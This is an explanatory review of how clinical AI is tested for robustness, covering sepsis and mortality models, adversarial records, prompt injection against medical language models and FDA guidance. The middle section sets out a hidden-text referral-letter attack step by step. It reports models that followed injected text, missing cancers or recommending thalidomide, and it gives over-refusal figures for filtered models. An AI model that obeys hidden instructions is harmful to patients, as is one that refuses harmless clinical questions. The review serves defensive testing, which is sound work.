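Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It replaced a weighted sum of inputs with a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Hospitals can also adjust the new version to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

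The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last row of the table adds a calculation that counts excluded patients as missed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
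| Threshold score that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per one followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis patients excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share caught if they count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The exclusions result from an input check. Epic found that scores in a patient's first hour vary too much if no blood count is available, and it advises hospitals to discard them. This is sensible, because clinicians then get no score instead of an unreliable one. But patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count had no usable score, and the study left them out, just as the eye-screening trial left out patients with unreadable photographs. Counting them as missed may be harsh, since doctors had little time to act on a warning and may have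 recognised many of these patients on arrival. Still, a hospital needs to know that the published accuracy might not cover up to 30% of its sepsis patients.

The threshold row matters even more to a hospital that copies another's settings. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases. With Emory's threshold of 37 it would have caught fewer, and nothing on the screen would have shown this. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding infections that begin before admission than those that begin in hospital, which would explain its weaker results at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres.

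A sepsis model can perform well when evaluated per patient but poorly when evaluated per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each score counts. The share of correct alerts was 14.5% per stay and about 4% per score, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, and the per-stay evaluation counts the patient as caught if any score reaches the threshold before the onset of sepsis. Nurses receive the alerts one at a time, so the per-score figure is closer to their workload unless the hospital silences repeats.

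Two features of the four-site study probably made the model look better. Every site had adjusted the model to local patients beforehand, so no site was truly unfamiliar. Doctors also saw the alerts, which may have prompted the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to define sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change after the sites began using the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

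### Healthy records changed into critical ones

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) constructed emergencies to test models, since waiting for real patients is a slow way to discover that a model misses a rare one. Their models used 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

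The researchers took the records of five survivors whose vital signs were all healthy. They replaced one or more vital signs with values from across the range seen in the data and left everything else unchanged. They labeled a record "death" if breathing rate or blood pressure stayed at a critical level for the whole 48 hours. They based nearly all the labels on published normal ranges, and two doctors reviewed 18 cases. To make 12 of those 18, the researchers started from three other healthy records and changed the values step by step in whichever direction most increased a model's error, producing patients who worsened over time. They generated 177,507 cases in all.

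The models failed to recognise 66% of the constructed cases, according to the paper's abstract. The table shows the share or number of cases that each of three models recognised. An LSTM is a neural network that processes the data hour by hour, in order, and the channel-wise version handles each vital sign separately before combining them.

| Model | One critical vital sign | Several critical vital signs | Worsening patients |
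|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The channel-wise LSTM did not respond to abnormally slow breathing. When body temperature fell below 34 °C, its predicted risk rose to no more than 0.08, below the 0.22 required for an alert. Logistic regression usually responded to only one end of a measurement's range because it adds up weighted inputs, so if fast breathing raises the total, slow breathing tends to lower it. Giving the models extra examples of patients who died did not reliably help. A transformer, a newer type of network, still failed to flag very slow breathing and high fever.

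Ordinary testing would hardly have revealed this. AUROC averages over all the patients who died, so a rare group among them has little weight. Suppose that 2% of deaths follow very slow breathing and that the model ranks all those patients below every survivor. If the AUROC for the other deaths is 0.86, then

$$\text{AUROC}=0.98\times 0.86+0.02\times 0=0.843$$

A complete failure on that group lowers AUROC by less than 0.02. The ordinary test set is also a random part of the same data, in which most vital signs lie near the middle of their range. Pias and colleagues measured how far the values in each test set lay from the training data and found a distance of 12.4 for the ordinary test set and 33.4 for the cases with several critical vital signs.

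The 66% does not estimate how many real patients such models would miss. All the cases with fixed critical values came from five people, so 177,507 cases contain far less information than that many separate patients would. Many patients with one critical reading survive because someone treats them, which makes "death" a doubtful label. Changing one vital sign alone can also produce an impossible set of readings. For example, raising only the diastolic blood pressure can put it above the systolic pressure, which is by definition the higher of the two.

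These objections affect the labels and the number of independent cases, but the idea of building cases from clinical rules survives them. A tester can take these steps:

1. Clinicians write rules such as "an adult who takes fewer than eight breaths a minute for an hour needs urgent attention". The correct answer is then an alert, whatever happens to the patient later.
2. The tester applies each rule to many real records that vary in age, diagnosis and treatment.
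3. Clinicians who have not seen the model's scores judge a sample and remove impossible cases.
4. The tester fixes the alert threshold, then counts the cases without an alert.
5. The tester runs the unaltered records too, because a model that raises an alert for everyone would pass the other steps.

### Pairs of records that differ in one vital sign

A tester often cannot say what a patient's exact risk should be, but can say that it should not fall when the patient gets worse. If *r* is the predicted risk, $x_j$ a record, $x'_j$ the same record with one vital sign made worse, and *η* a small allowance for noise, then over *P* pairs

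$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x'_j)<r(x_j)-\eta\big]$$

Pias and colleagues found that models sometimes gave sicker patients a lower risk. Logistic regression gave every record with six critically high vital signs a lower risk than the healthy original. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.58 to a patient with a moderate loss of consciousness, but 0.01 to one with the same eye and verbal responses and a worse movement response.

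In the invented example below, a 70-year-old woman has pneumonia, and the model raises an alert at a risk of 0.25. The tester changes only her breathing rate.

| Breaths per minute | Predicted risk | Compared with | Difference | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.14 | – | – | No |
| 24 | 0.20 | 18 | +0.06 | No |
| 30 | 0.28 | 24 | +0.08 | Yes |
| 36 | 0.22 | 30 | −0.06 | No |
| 8 | 0.11 | 18 | −0.03 | No |

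With an allowance of 0.01, two of the four pairs are violations. A tester who compared only 18 and 36 breaths would have seen the risk rise from 0.14 to 0.22 and passed the model. Including 30 breaths in the comparison shows that the alert disappears as she gets worse. One possible cause is that the training data contained few patients who breathed that fast.

A model that gives every patient a risk of 0.14 never violates the rule. The channel-wise LSTM showed a milder form of this problem with cold patients, whose predicted risk rose slightly but stayed far below the alert threshold. Paired tests should therefore be run alongside the rule-based cases, which check whether the risk rises far enough.

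Some violations are medically correct. In severe chronic lung disease, doctors often aim for an oxygen saturation of about 88% to 92%, so a drop from 97% to 91% in a patient on oxygen may be an improvement. If a ventilator sets the breathing rate, a change in that rate may reflect only a new setting. The correct response also depends on what the score predicts. Falling blood pressure together with a sudden loss of red blood cells suggests bleeding, so a model may reasonably lower the risk of sepsis while the risk of death goes up. Clinicians should write down such exceptions before the test, because a manufacturer that adds them after seeing the violations could excuse almost any failure.

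### Holding out months and hospitals

To find out how a model copes with a different mix of patients, or with different habits of ordering tests and recording data, the tester needs data from whole periods and whole hospitals that were not used in development. Constructed records cannot show this. A random split is not enough either, because it puts patients from the same ward and the same week into both training and test data.

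The developer can hold out a period by training on records up to a chosen date, fixing the threshold, and testing on later records. The best dates fall just before a known change, such as a new laboratory analyser or a record-system upgrade. The test should supply each stored result at the time the ward received it. If the files list a blood result under the time the sample was taken, the model could receive a value at 8 a.m. that nurses didn't have until 10 a.m.

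To test the model on unfamiliar hospitals, the developer retrains it repeatedly, leaving out a different hospital each time. The report needs a separate row for each hospital, with sensitivity and alert burden at the threshold chosen on the other hospitals. Averaging the results from Michigan and Emory would have hidden the difference between their thresholds of 14 and 37.

Reporting results both before and after local adjustment would answer manufacturers who might object that the test is too strict because no customer runs the model unadjusted. A small hospital with few sepsis cases could use the difference to see how much performance it would lose if it cannot adjust the model well. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not measure this difference because all their sites had already adjusted the model.

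Tests on held-out past data cover only changes that have already happened somewhere. For example, tests on records from before 2020 would not have included COVID-19 patients. A hospital therefore also needs to count alerts daily and have a plan for suspending them.

### Keeping altered records medically plausible

An attack that relies on an impossible patient record is weak evidence against a model, because a simple check would reject the record. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) uses 247 rules to prevent such records. The system under attack asks each person up to eight questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The data came from a US household health survey.

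After an attack changes the answers in a record, the software checks them against the rules. Some rules limit single values, others require related answers to agree, and others apply only under a condition. For example, if a person is pregnant, they must be female and aged 15 to 50. If an answer breaks a rule, the software moves it to a nearby permitted value and checks again, since one correction can break another rule. It rejects the record if no correction works. When an attack changed a man's record to say he was pregnant, for instance, the software reversed that answer and kept the other changes.

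Liu attacked 1,000 records that the system had classified correctly. Across seven limits on the size of the changes, the simplest attack reversed an average of 33.1% of the predictions and the strongest 64.7%. At the tightest limit, which let age change by about three years, they reversed 18.4% and 36.5%. The loosest limit allowed any answer to be changed to any other, and Liu concedes that a clinician would easily notice changes of that size.

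The attacks also required full knowledge of the model, and the results provide little evidence about whether an attack could make a sick patient look healthy. Only 4.5% of the people in the survey data died within four years, so most of the 1,000 records probably belonged to survivors, and most successful attacks probably turned a low risk into a high one.

The rules have been tested less than the paper's headline figure suggests. Its 97.6% success rate in producing plausible records means that 41 of 42 combinations of attack and limit passed the first range check, not that 97.6% of individual records were plausible. Some example rules concern blood glucose and blood pressure, which are not among the 50 answers the model used. A deeper problem is that a corrected value can be plausible but wrong for the patient. When an attack changed the body mass index of an obese 25-year-old from 35 to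 18, the software corrected it to 22.5.

Whether that matters depends on the threat model. A clinician with the patient in the room would notice the error, but an online form would accept it, and anyone filling in the form can enter false information without access to the software. For paired tests, the altered record must also be a believable later state of the same patient, so the rules need limits on how fast each value can change. The tester should report how many records each rule corrected or rejected, and ask clinicians to judge a mix of altered and real records without telling them which are which.

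## Clinical language models tested with hidden instructions and unusual text

Large language models (LLMs) write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Hospitals use them to summarise records, draft notes and answer clinicians' questions. Testers can list the inputs of a sepsis model because a record has fixed fields, each with a plausible range. They cannot list everything a language model will receive, because it accepts any text and some models also accept images.

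Two other properties make testing harder. The same input can produce different outputs, because the software usually picks each word at random from the most likely candidates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word. The model also receives the developer's instructions, the clinician's question and the patient's documents as one input, with no firm boundary between them. *Prompt injection* exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, and the model then follows them as if its user had given them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes the fault as treating input as instructions rather than data.

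### From a referral letter to a wrong summary

Suppose that a hospital uses a language model to summarise referral letters and mark the urgent ones. An attack could proceed as follows:

1. Before the letter reaches the hospital, someone adds a sentence in white type on a white background.
2. The hospital's software extracts the text from the file. Extraction ignores colour, so the hidden sentence looks like all the others.
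3. The software joins the letter to its standing instructions and the clinician's request, then sends everything to the model.
4. The model obeys the added sentence and writes a summary that leaves out a suspicious lump.
5. A clinician reads the summary, which looks normal, and books a routine appointment.

An attacker can write the instruction on a scan itself, in faint or tiny letters. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside practices often send images to hospitals on unprotected discs. Hospitals may then pass the images on to an outside company that runs the model, and a malicious browser extension could alter the request on the way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker needs only a place to put content that the model will read,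 not access to the conversation between clinician and model.

A file hash can reveal later changes to an X-ray, but it does not help if the hidden sentence was in the letter from the start. A tester can instead plant a harmless instruction at each entry point, such as the letter's text, the file's metadata, an image or a stored guideline. The tester can then compare the model's output with its output for the clean version to see which entry points let instructions through.

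### Instructions written on cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues tested four vision-language models, which read both images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. They injected an instruction to call the organ healthy, placing it in the text of the request, in the image, or in an earlier image in the same conversation. They also varied the size and contrast of the lettering and ran each combination three times.

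A physician judged whether each answer missed the cancer and counted refusals as harmless. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how many cancers the attack caused each model to miss, out of those the model would otherwise have found.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Otherwise found, but lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
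| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The paper defines the attack success rate as the rise in missed cancers, which is 67 percentage points for GPT-4o and 51 for Reka Core. Reka Core's lower rate doesn't show that it is more resistant, because it missed more cancers without an attack and so an attack could cause fewer additional misses. Counting success only among cases that the model gets right without an attack would correct for this. The exact number of trials is also unclear, because the paper reports 594 attacks but its counts for the four models add up to 509.

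Tiny or faint lettering worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it. The researchers tried to stop the attacks by reminding the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and doing both. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited, and the ethical reminder alone reduced the success rate of attacks on it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

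The injections in the request are weaker evidence than those in the images, because the researchers put them openly in the user's own message, and a model that follows its user's instructions is working as its developer intended. All 18 patients had cancer, so the experiment does not show whether an injection can make a model report a tumour that isn't there.

### Unsafe advice after an altered question

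*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested whether prompt injection could make a chatbot recommend a harmful treatment. The study used 12 invented patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. At the third turn of each six-turn conversation, software added hidden material to the patient's message, either tailored to the patient's situation or citing invented studies and guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn.

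Three runs per patient and model produced 108 conversations with the attack and 108 without it. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the attacked conversations (94.4%) and 4 of the others (3.7%). The attack succeeded in every conversation with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and in 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

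The attacks had a high success rate for both the milder and the much more dangerous advice. In 45 of the attacked conversations, the target was red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and all the attacks succeeded. The other 63 involved opioids, a dangerous drug combination or drugs that harm a fetus, and 57 attacks succeeded (90%).

In October 2025, the researchers also tested three larger models with a revised attack that promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. These results show that the attack can work on these models, but with only five runs of one scenario, even five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 50%.

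In this threat model, the attacker changes the patient's own message, for example through a browser extension, and anyone with that much control could also change the answer on the screen. A hospital that wants to know whether its software can safely read outside letters needs a test in which the attacker controls only the letter.

### Whether newer models resist better

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison over time in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They tested two generations of Google's Gemini and two other models on the same 100 video clips. The tasks included finding bleeding, polyps and forgotten needles. The attack added a false statement to the question or a false status display to the video. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

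| Model | No attack | False text in the question | False display throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 30 points when it was shown the false display, while its predecessor's fell by 52. Its answers sometimes included a warning that the display did not match the video, but it still got half the clips wrong. The team ran the tests in February 2026 on models from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones.

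The false display imitated the output of another detection program and contained no command. A human assistant might also trust such a display. This kind of attack is harder to filter out than an order to ignore earlier instructions, because it resembles the information the model is supposed to use.

In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner found the same difficulty with written records. They took 591 medical exam cases and added to each a passage arguing for a wrong answer, using eight styles of attack. They counted an attack as successful if a model that had been right switched to the attacker's answer. Attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases with Qwen3.8-27B and 52.2% with the older Llama-3.3-70B. Letting several copies of a model discuss the case did not reliably help, and one such system using Llama had a higher attack success rate of 60.9%. All the copies read the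 same altered record, so they tended to make the same mistake.

Existing defences worked well against injected commands but much less well against a note that presented the wrong answer as the consensus of specialists. Even with the best existing defence, the note succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. When the researchers separately asked a deceived model whether the patient's findings supported the injected text, it rejected the text 84% to 89% of the time.

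Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this result. One model separates the patient's findings from clinical opinions, and another checks whether the findings support each opinion. The system deletes unsupported opinions and decides again. Attack success dropped to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and accuracy on unaltered cases changed by no more than 0.4 points. Sakib and colleagues report that the defence also remained effective against adaptive attacks. The second model in Clusmann and colleagues' experiment probably failed because it saw the same altered image and the first model's answer. The checker in this defence instead relies on findings kept apart from the opinions. Because the defence treats findings as evidence, testers should also try invented findings, such as a false blood result.

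Where the attacker puts the text also matters. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 older open models with injections in the user's question and in documents that the software had retrieved. Attacks in questions led to severely harmful answers 64% to 99% of the time, compared with 2% to 64% for attacks in documents. The two groups of attacks used different medical questions, so location may explain only part of the gap. With altered documents, 53% to 92% of the answers were at least moderately harmful.

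These studies suggest that some newer models resist attacks better, but they don't show that success rates have generally fallen to a safe level. The models, attacks and definitions of success differ too much for the results to show a trend. A successful attack can also do more harm when the software is an *agent*, which can take actions such as ordering a drug or editing a record. The systems that Sakib and colleagues tested only discussed cases. Outside medicine, the *Systematic Survey* cites success rates above 60% for injections against agents with several tools and 50% to 80% against agents that write software. Some of those figures come from older models, and none shows how often a clinical agent would change a prescription. A tester of such an agent should count the actions it takes in a copy of the record system, since it could write a harmless reply and still place a harmful order.

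### Innocent text that models misread

False or unusual text often reaches a model even when no one is attacking it. A doctor may copy an old error into a new note, or a patient may describe symptoms in a dialect. A scoping review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, distinguishes adversarial prompts from misleading ones and from ordinary variations in context.

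Models often repeat false details they are given. *Multi model assurance analysis* (2025) tested models on 300 invented cases checked by physicians, each with one fabricated detail. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A cautionary instruction reduced the rate, but not to zero. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a later study of nine models, with more than a million prompts, which also found that models can repeat false claims placed in realistic hospital notes.

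An accurate description in unfamiliar wording can also change a model's diagnosis. For *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 short cases, 11 of COVID-19, 5 of other pneumonia and 4 of healthy people. They wrote each case in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and English influenced by Yoruba, a Nigerian language. They tested two models at a temperature of zero, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and N-ATLAS, which was built for Nigerian languages. Each model had to choose one of the three diagnoses.

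| Wording | Llama, correct | N-ATLAS, correct | Llama, same diagnosis as in English | N-ATLAS, same diagnosis as in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 | – | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Yoruba-influenced English | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

On Pidgin, N-ATLAS was right 11 times, the same as a program that always answers COVID-19. N-ATLAS's diagnosis changed for half the patients when only the wording changed. That is enough to show that the problem exists and needs investigation, provided the versions contain the same clinical facts, which clinicians who speak Pidgin should confirm.

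Twenty cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Even if they were a random sample of patients, a 50% rate of changed diagnoses would have a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. About 400 cases would narrow the interval to roughly five percentage points either side.

The drop in accuracy is even less certain. The published counts for N-ATLAS on Pidgin mean that either eight cases went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, or seven went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. If Pidgin did not affect the error rate, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the first 11% of the time, and as the second 7% of the time. For Llama, all three changes were from right to wrong, and chance would produce a split that uneven 25% of the time. The sample is also too small to show that N-ATLAS is generally more fragile than Llama.

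### Six classes of risk and a test for each

Injected instructions, fabricated details and messages in Pidgin need different tests. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, January 2026) divides the risks of language-model features into six classes.

| Risk | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with reference answers from experts, and checks that answers agree with the retrieved documents |
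| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the system must refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | Invented patient identifiers planted in the data, injected instructions, and checks of the logs |
| Bias | Pairs of prompts that differ only in a patient's age, sex or ethnicity |
| Instability after changes | A fixed set of cases, run again after a change to the model, its instructions or its documents |
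| Adversarial use and misuse | A search for new ways to make the system fail, with each success added to the permanent tests |

The fifth class matters because a supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the hospital's software. The tester checks the new output for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaked identifiers, but Zhou does not require it to match the old output word for word. The paired prompts for bias could also include the same case in English and Pidgin.

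Zhou's framework draws on experience with an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations. Zhou also notes that the same input can produce different outputs, but doesn't specify how many times to run each input, how to combine the results or what the pass mark should be.

### A prompt that fails once in 20 runs

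Suppose a tester asks a model for a child's dose of an antibiotic 20 times, in the same words. The model gives the right dose 19 times and a tenfold overdose once. If the tester scored only one of those runs, picked at random, the report would give a failure rate of 0% (a 95% chance) or 100% (a 5% chance), instead of the 5% observed across all 20 runs.

If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is

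$$P(\text{at least one failure})=1-(1-p)^n$$

| Runs | Chance of seeing a failure when *p* = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

Several of the studies above used three runs, which would usually miss this fault. A hospital that sent the request 400 times a week would receive about 20 wrong doses. An attacker who can send 20 altered letters has a 64% chance that at least one works.

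Even 20 runs give only a rough estimate. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.1% to 25%, and no failures in 20 with a rate of up to about 14%. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal to recommend thalidomide in all three runs is therefore weak evidence of safety. A model that recommended it 60% of the time would still refuse three times in a row in about 6% of such tests.

If a tester runs 100 prompts once each and sees five failures, the average failure rate is probably near 5%, but the tester cannot tell whether those five prompts always fail or all 100 fail occasionally. In the first case, the developer could fix the failures by studying those five prompts, but in the second, the next run would produce a different set of failures.

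The tester should report the number of failures and runs for each prompt, the average failure rate across prompts, and the share of prompts that failed at least once. A prompt should fail if even one run produces an error that could kill a patient. A failed run must stay in the record even if a rerun succeeds. The runs should use the same temperature as the finished product, because a test at temperature zero can miss failures that appear at higher temperatures. The tester should also vary the wording, because 20 runs of one question do not show how the model responds when a nurse words it differently.

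### What a safe failure looks like in text

A language model fails safely when it refuses, asks for missing information, or passes the case to a clinician, and makes clear that it has not given a full answer. The right response depends on the input, so clinicians should decide which responses are acceptable before the test.

| Input | Safe failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| A letter with hidden text addressed to the software | Withhold the summary and send the letter to a clinician with a warning | A summary that follows the hidden text |
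| A request for a child's dose without the child's weight | Ask for the weight | A dose based on an assumed weight |
| Symptoms in a dialect the model reads unreliably | Pass the message to someone who speaks the dialect | A diagnosis with no warning |

As with a withheld X-ray, a refusal is safe only if somebody takes over the case. The test should check whether the patient's message reached a person, and how quickly.

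Published studies often do not separate safe failures from correct answers. Clusmann and colleagues counted a refusal as harmless, so a model that refused every image would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues excluded the 7% of outputs that Qwen 2.5-VL blocked. Gabriel and Yusuf required their models to choose a diagnosis, with no option for input they could not interpret. A test report should count safe failures separately. It should not count a disclaimer added to every answer as a warning, because it does not help the reader tell wrong answers from right ones.

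### Harmless questions that the model refuses

*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request that the system should have answered. It is the text equivalent of needless withholding. For example, a filter that blocks the word "overdose" might stop a nurse from asking how to treat one. In 2024, Clusmann and colleagues could not test Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images.

Lee, Jang and Choi measured both harmful answers and refusals of harmless medical questions. Qwen-2.5-72B refused 3.1% of the harmless questions, and Meditron-70B, a medical model, refused 16.0%. BioMistral-7B refused none of them but gave severely harmful answers to 94% of the attacks in users' questions.

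Adding a combined set of filters to Meditron-70B reduced the rate of severe harm caused by altered documents from 53.1% to 37.5%, but raised the refusal rate for harmless questions to 33.6%. If a hospital asked it 10,000 questions and ten of them retrieved an altered document, the filters would prevent one or two severely harmful answers and refuse about 1,760 more harmless questions. Clinicians would probably stop using such a system, or turn to a public chatbot with fewer safeguards.

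Over-refusal also depends on how realistic the harmless inputs are. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, two detectors withheld the answer whenever they flagged a record, and accuracy on unaltered exam cases did not change. But real hospital notes contain many genuine instructions, such as an order to stop a blood thinner before surgery, which a detector could wrongly flag as an injection. The test set for over-refusal should therefore come from the hospital's own letters and notes, including untidy ones.

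### Grading answers with another model

Running each prompt many times soon produces more answers than clinicians can read. A hundred prompts run 20 times each give 2,000 answers, and testing each new version of the system adds another 2,000. Many researchers therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the answers.

The judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B, also makes mistakes. Lee, Jang and Choi chose it after comparing three candidates on 150 labelled cases, where it identified 75% of the high-severity ones. In the main experiment, the software could read only 72.8% of its 8,515 grades, and the researchers counted the rest as unsafe. This rule is cautious, but some of the reported harm may reflect badly formatted grades rather than unsafe answers. When other models graded the same answers to attacks in documents, their grades matched the main judge's on whether the harm was severe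 in only 75% to 79% of cases. Two clinicians who graded 300 answers agreed with each other on whether the harm was severe 97% of the time, but this does not show that the judge was right.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low failure rate. Suppose that 40 of 2,000 answers are harmful, and that the judge recognises 75% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It flags 30 harmful answers and 98 safe ones, so the reported harm rate is 6.4% when the true rate is 2%. Checking only the flagged answers would correct the 98 false alarms but not find the 10 harmful answers that the judge passed. Clinicians also need to read a random sample of the answers it passed.

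The judge may also share the weaknesses of the system it grades. Qwen-2.5-72B helped to build the attacks in *MPIB*, graded the answers and was one of the models under test. Sakib and colleagues also used Qwen3.8-27B both as a test subject and as the judge of free-text answers. If both models treat the same false guideline as correct, the judge will pass the error. An answer that repeats the injected text may also influence the judge directly, so the test should include known harmful answers containing such text, to check whether the judge still marks them as failures.

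Testers can avoid some of this by choosing outcomes that simple software can check, such as whether a dose is within a permitted range or which option the model selected. A judge model is more useful for free text. Clinicians can first grade a few hundred answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Testers can then report how often the judge missed harm and how often it flagged harmless answers, and repeat the comparison whenever the judge model changes.

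## What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

Manufacturers usually have to send the FDA evidence that their clinical AI software is safe and effective before they can sell it in the United States. The agency's detailed published advice on this evidence recommends some of the tests described above, such as checking how an image-quality filter changes the results. The FDA has no general requirement to test devices on OOD inputs or unseen attacks.

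### Three routes to market, and what binds a manufacturer

The FDA's review route depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device, called a *predicate*, is already on the market. According to DataGuidance, high-risk devices need *premarket approval*. A low- to moderate-risk device goes through a *510(k)* notification if it has a predicate and a *De Novo* request if it has none. In a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate. IDx-DR took the De Novo route.

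The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's regulations under it legally require the manufacturer to, among other things, have a quality system, provide adequate labelling, and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Special controls, such as those for eye-screening software, are also binding.

FDA guidance is advisory. The main document on AI is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025. In it, "should" means "suggested or recommended, but not required", and a manufacturer may use any other approach that satisfies the law. Manufacturers still have reason to follow the advice, because the FDA also decides on their applications and can ask for more information during its review.

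The document was still a draft on October 2, 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the same fiscal year. Neither is certain to appear on time, since one of the seven final documents on the priority lists was carried over from last year.

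Some clinical software does not need FDA review. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In guidance from January 2026, the FDA explains how it applies these conditions and takes a lenient approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

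An X-ray classifier cannot qualify for this exemption because it analyses images, but a language model that recommends how urgently to treat a referred patient might. If an instruction hidden in the referral letter made the model leave a lump out of its summary, a clinician who read the whole letter would find the lump, but hospitals buy such software to save clinicians that reading.

### Robustness to foreseeable changes

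The draft deals with robustness mainly in one sentence, which states that manufacturers should assess how the model copes with "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", to an extent that depends on the risk. The FDA does not define "reasonably foreseeable" or list the changes to test. A new scanner, a pen mark on the skin and a child's X-ray sent to a program for adults are all foreseeable, since each has already occurred. A manufacturer can also foresee that some patients will have diseases missing from the training data, even though nobody can name them all. A cautious manufacturer could therefore read the sentence as a reason to hold out whole diseases from training and test on them, as Guha Roy and colleagues did, while another might consider a few brightness adjustments enough.

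The FDA says in an appendix that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifted or rotated images, changes in lighting, and random noise, particularly in skin apps that use a phone's own camera. It mentions these in connection with *precision studies*, which repeat a measurement on the same patient, either with the same operator and device or with different ones. These studies measure ordinary variation and do not search for the most harmful change.

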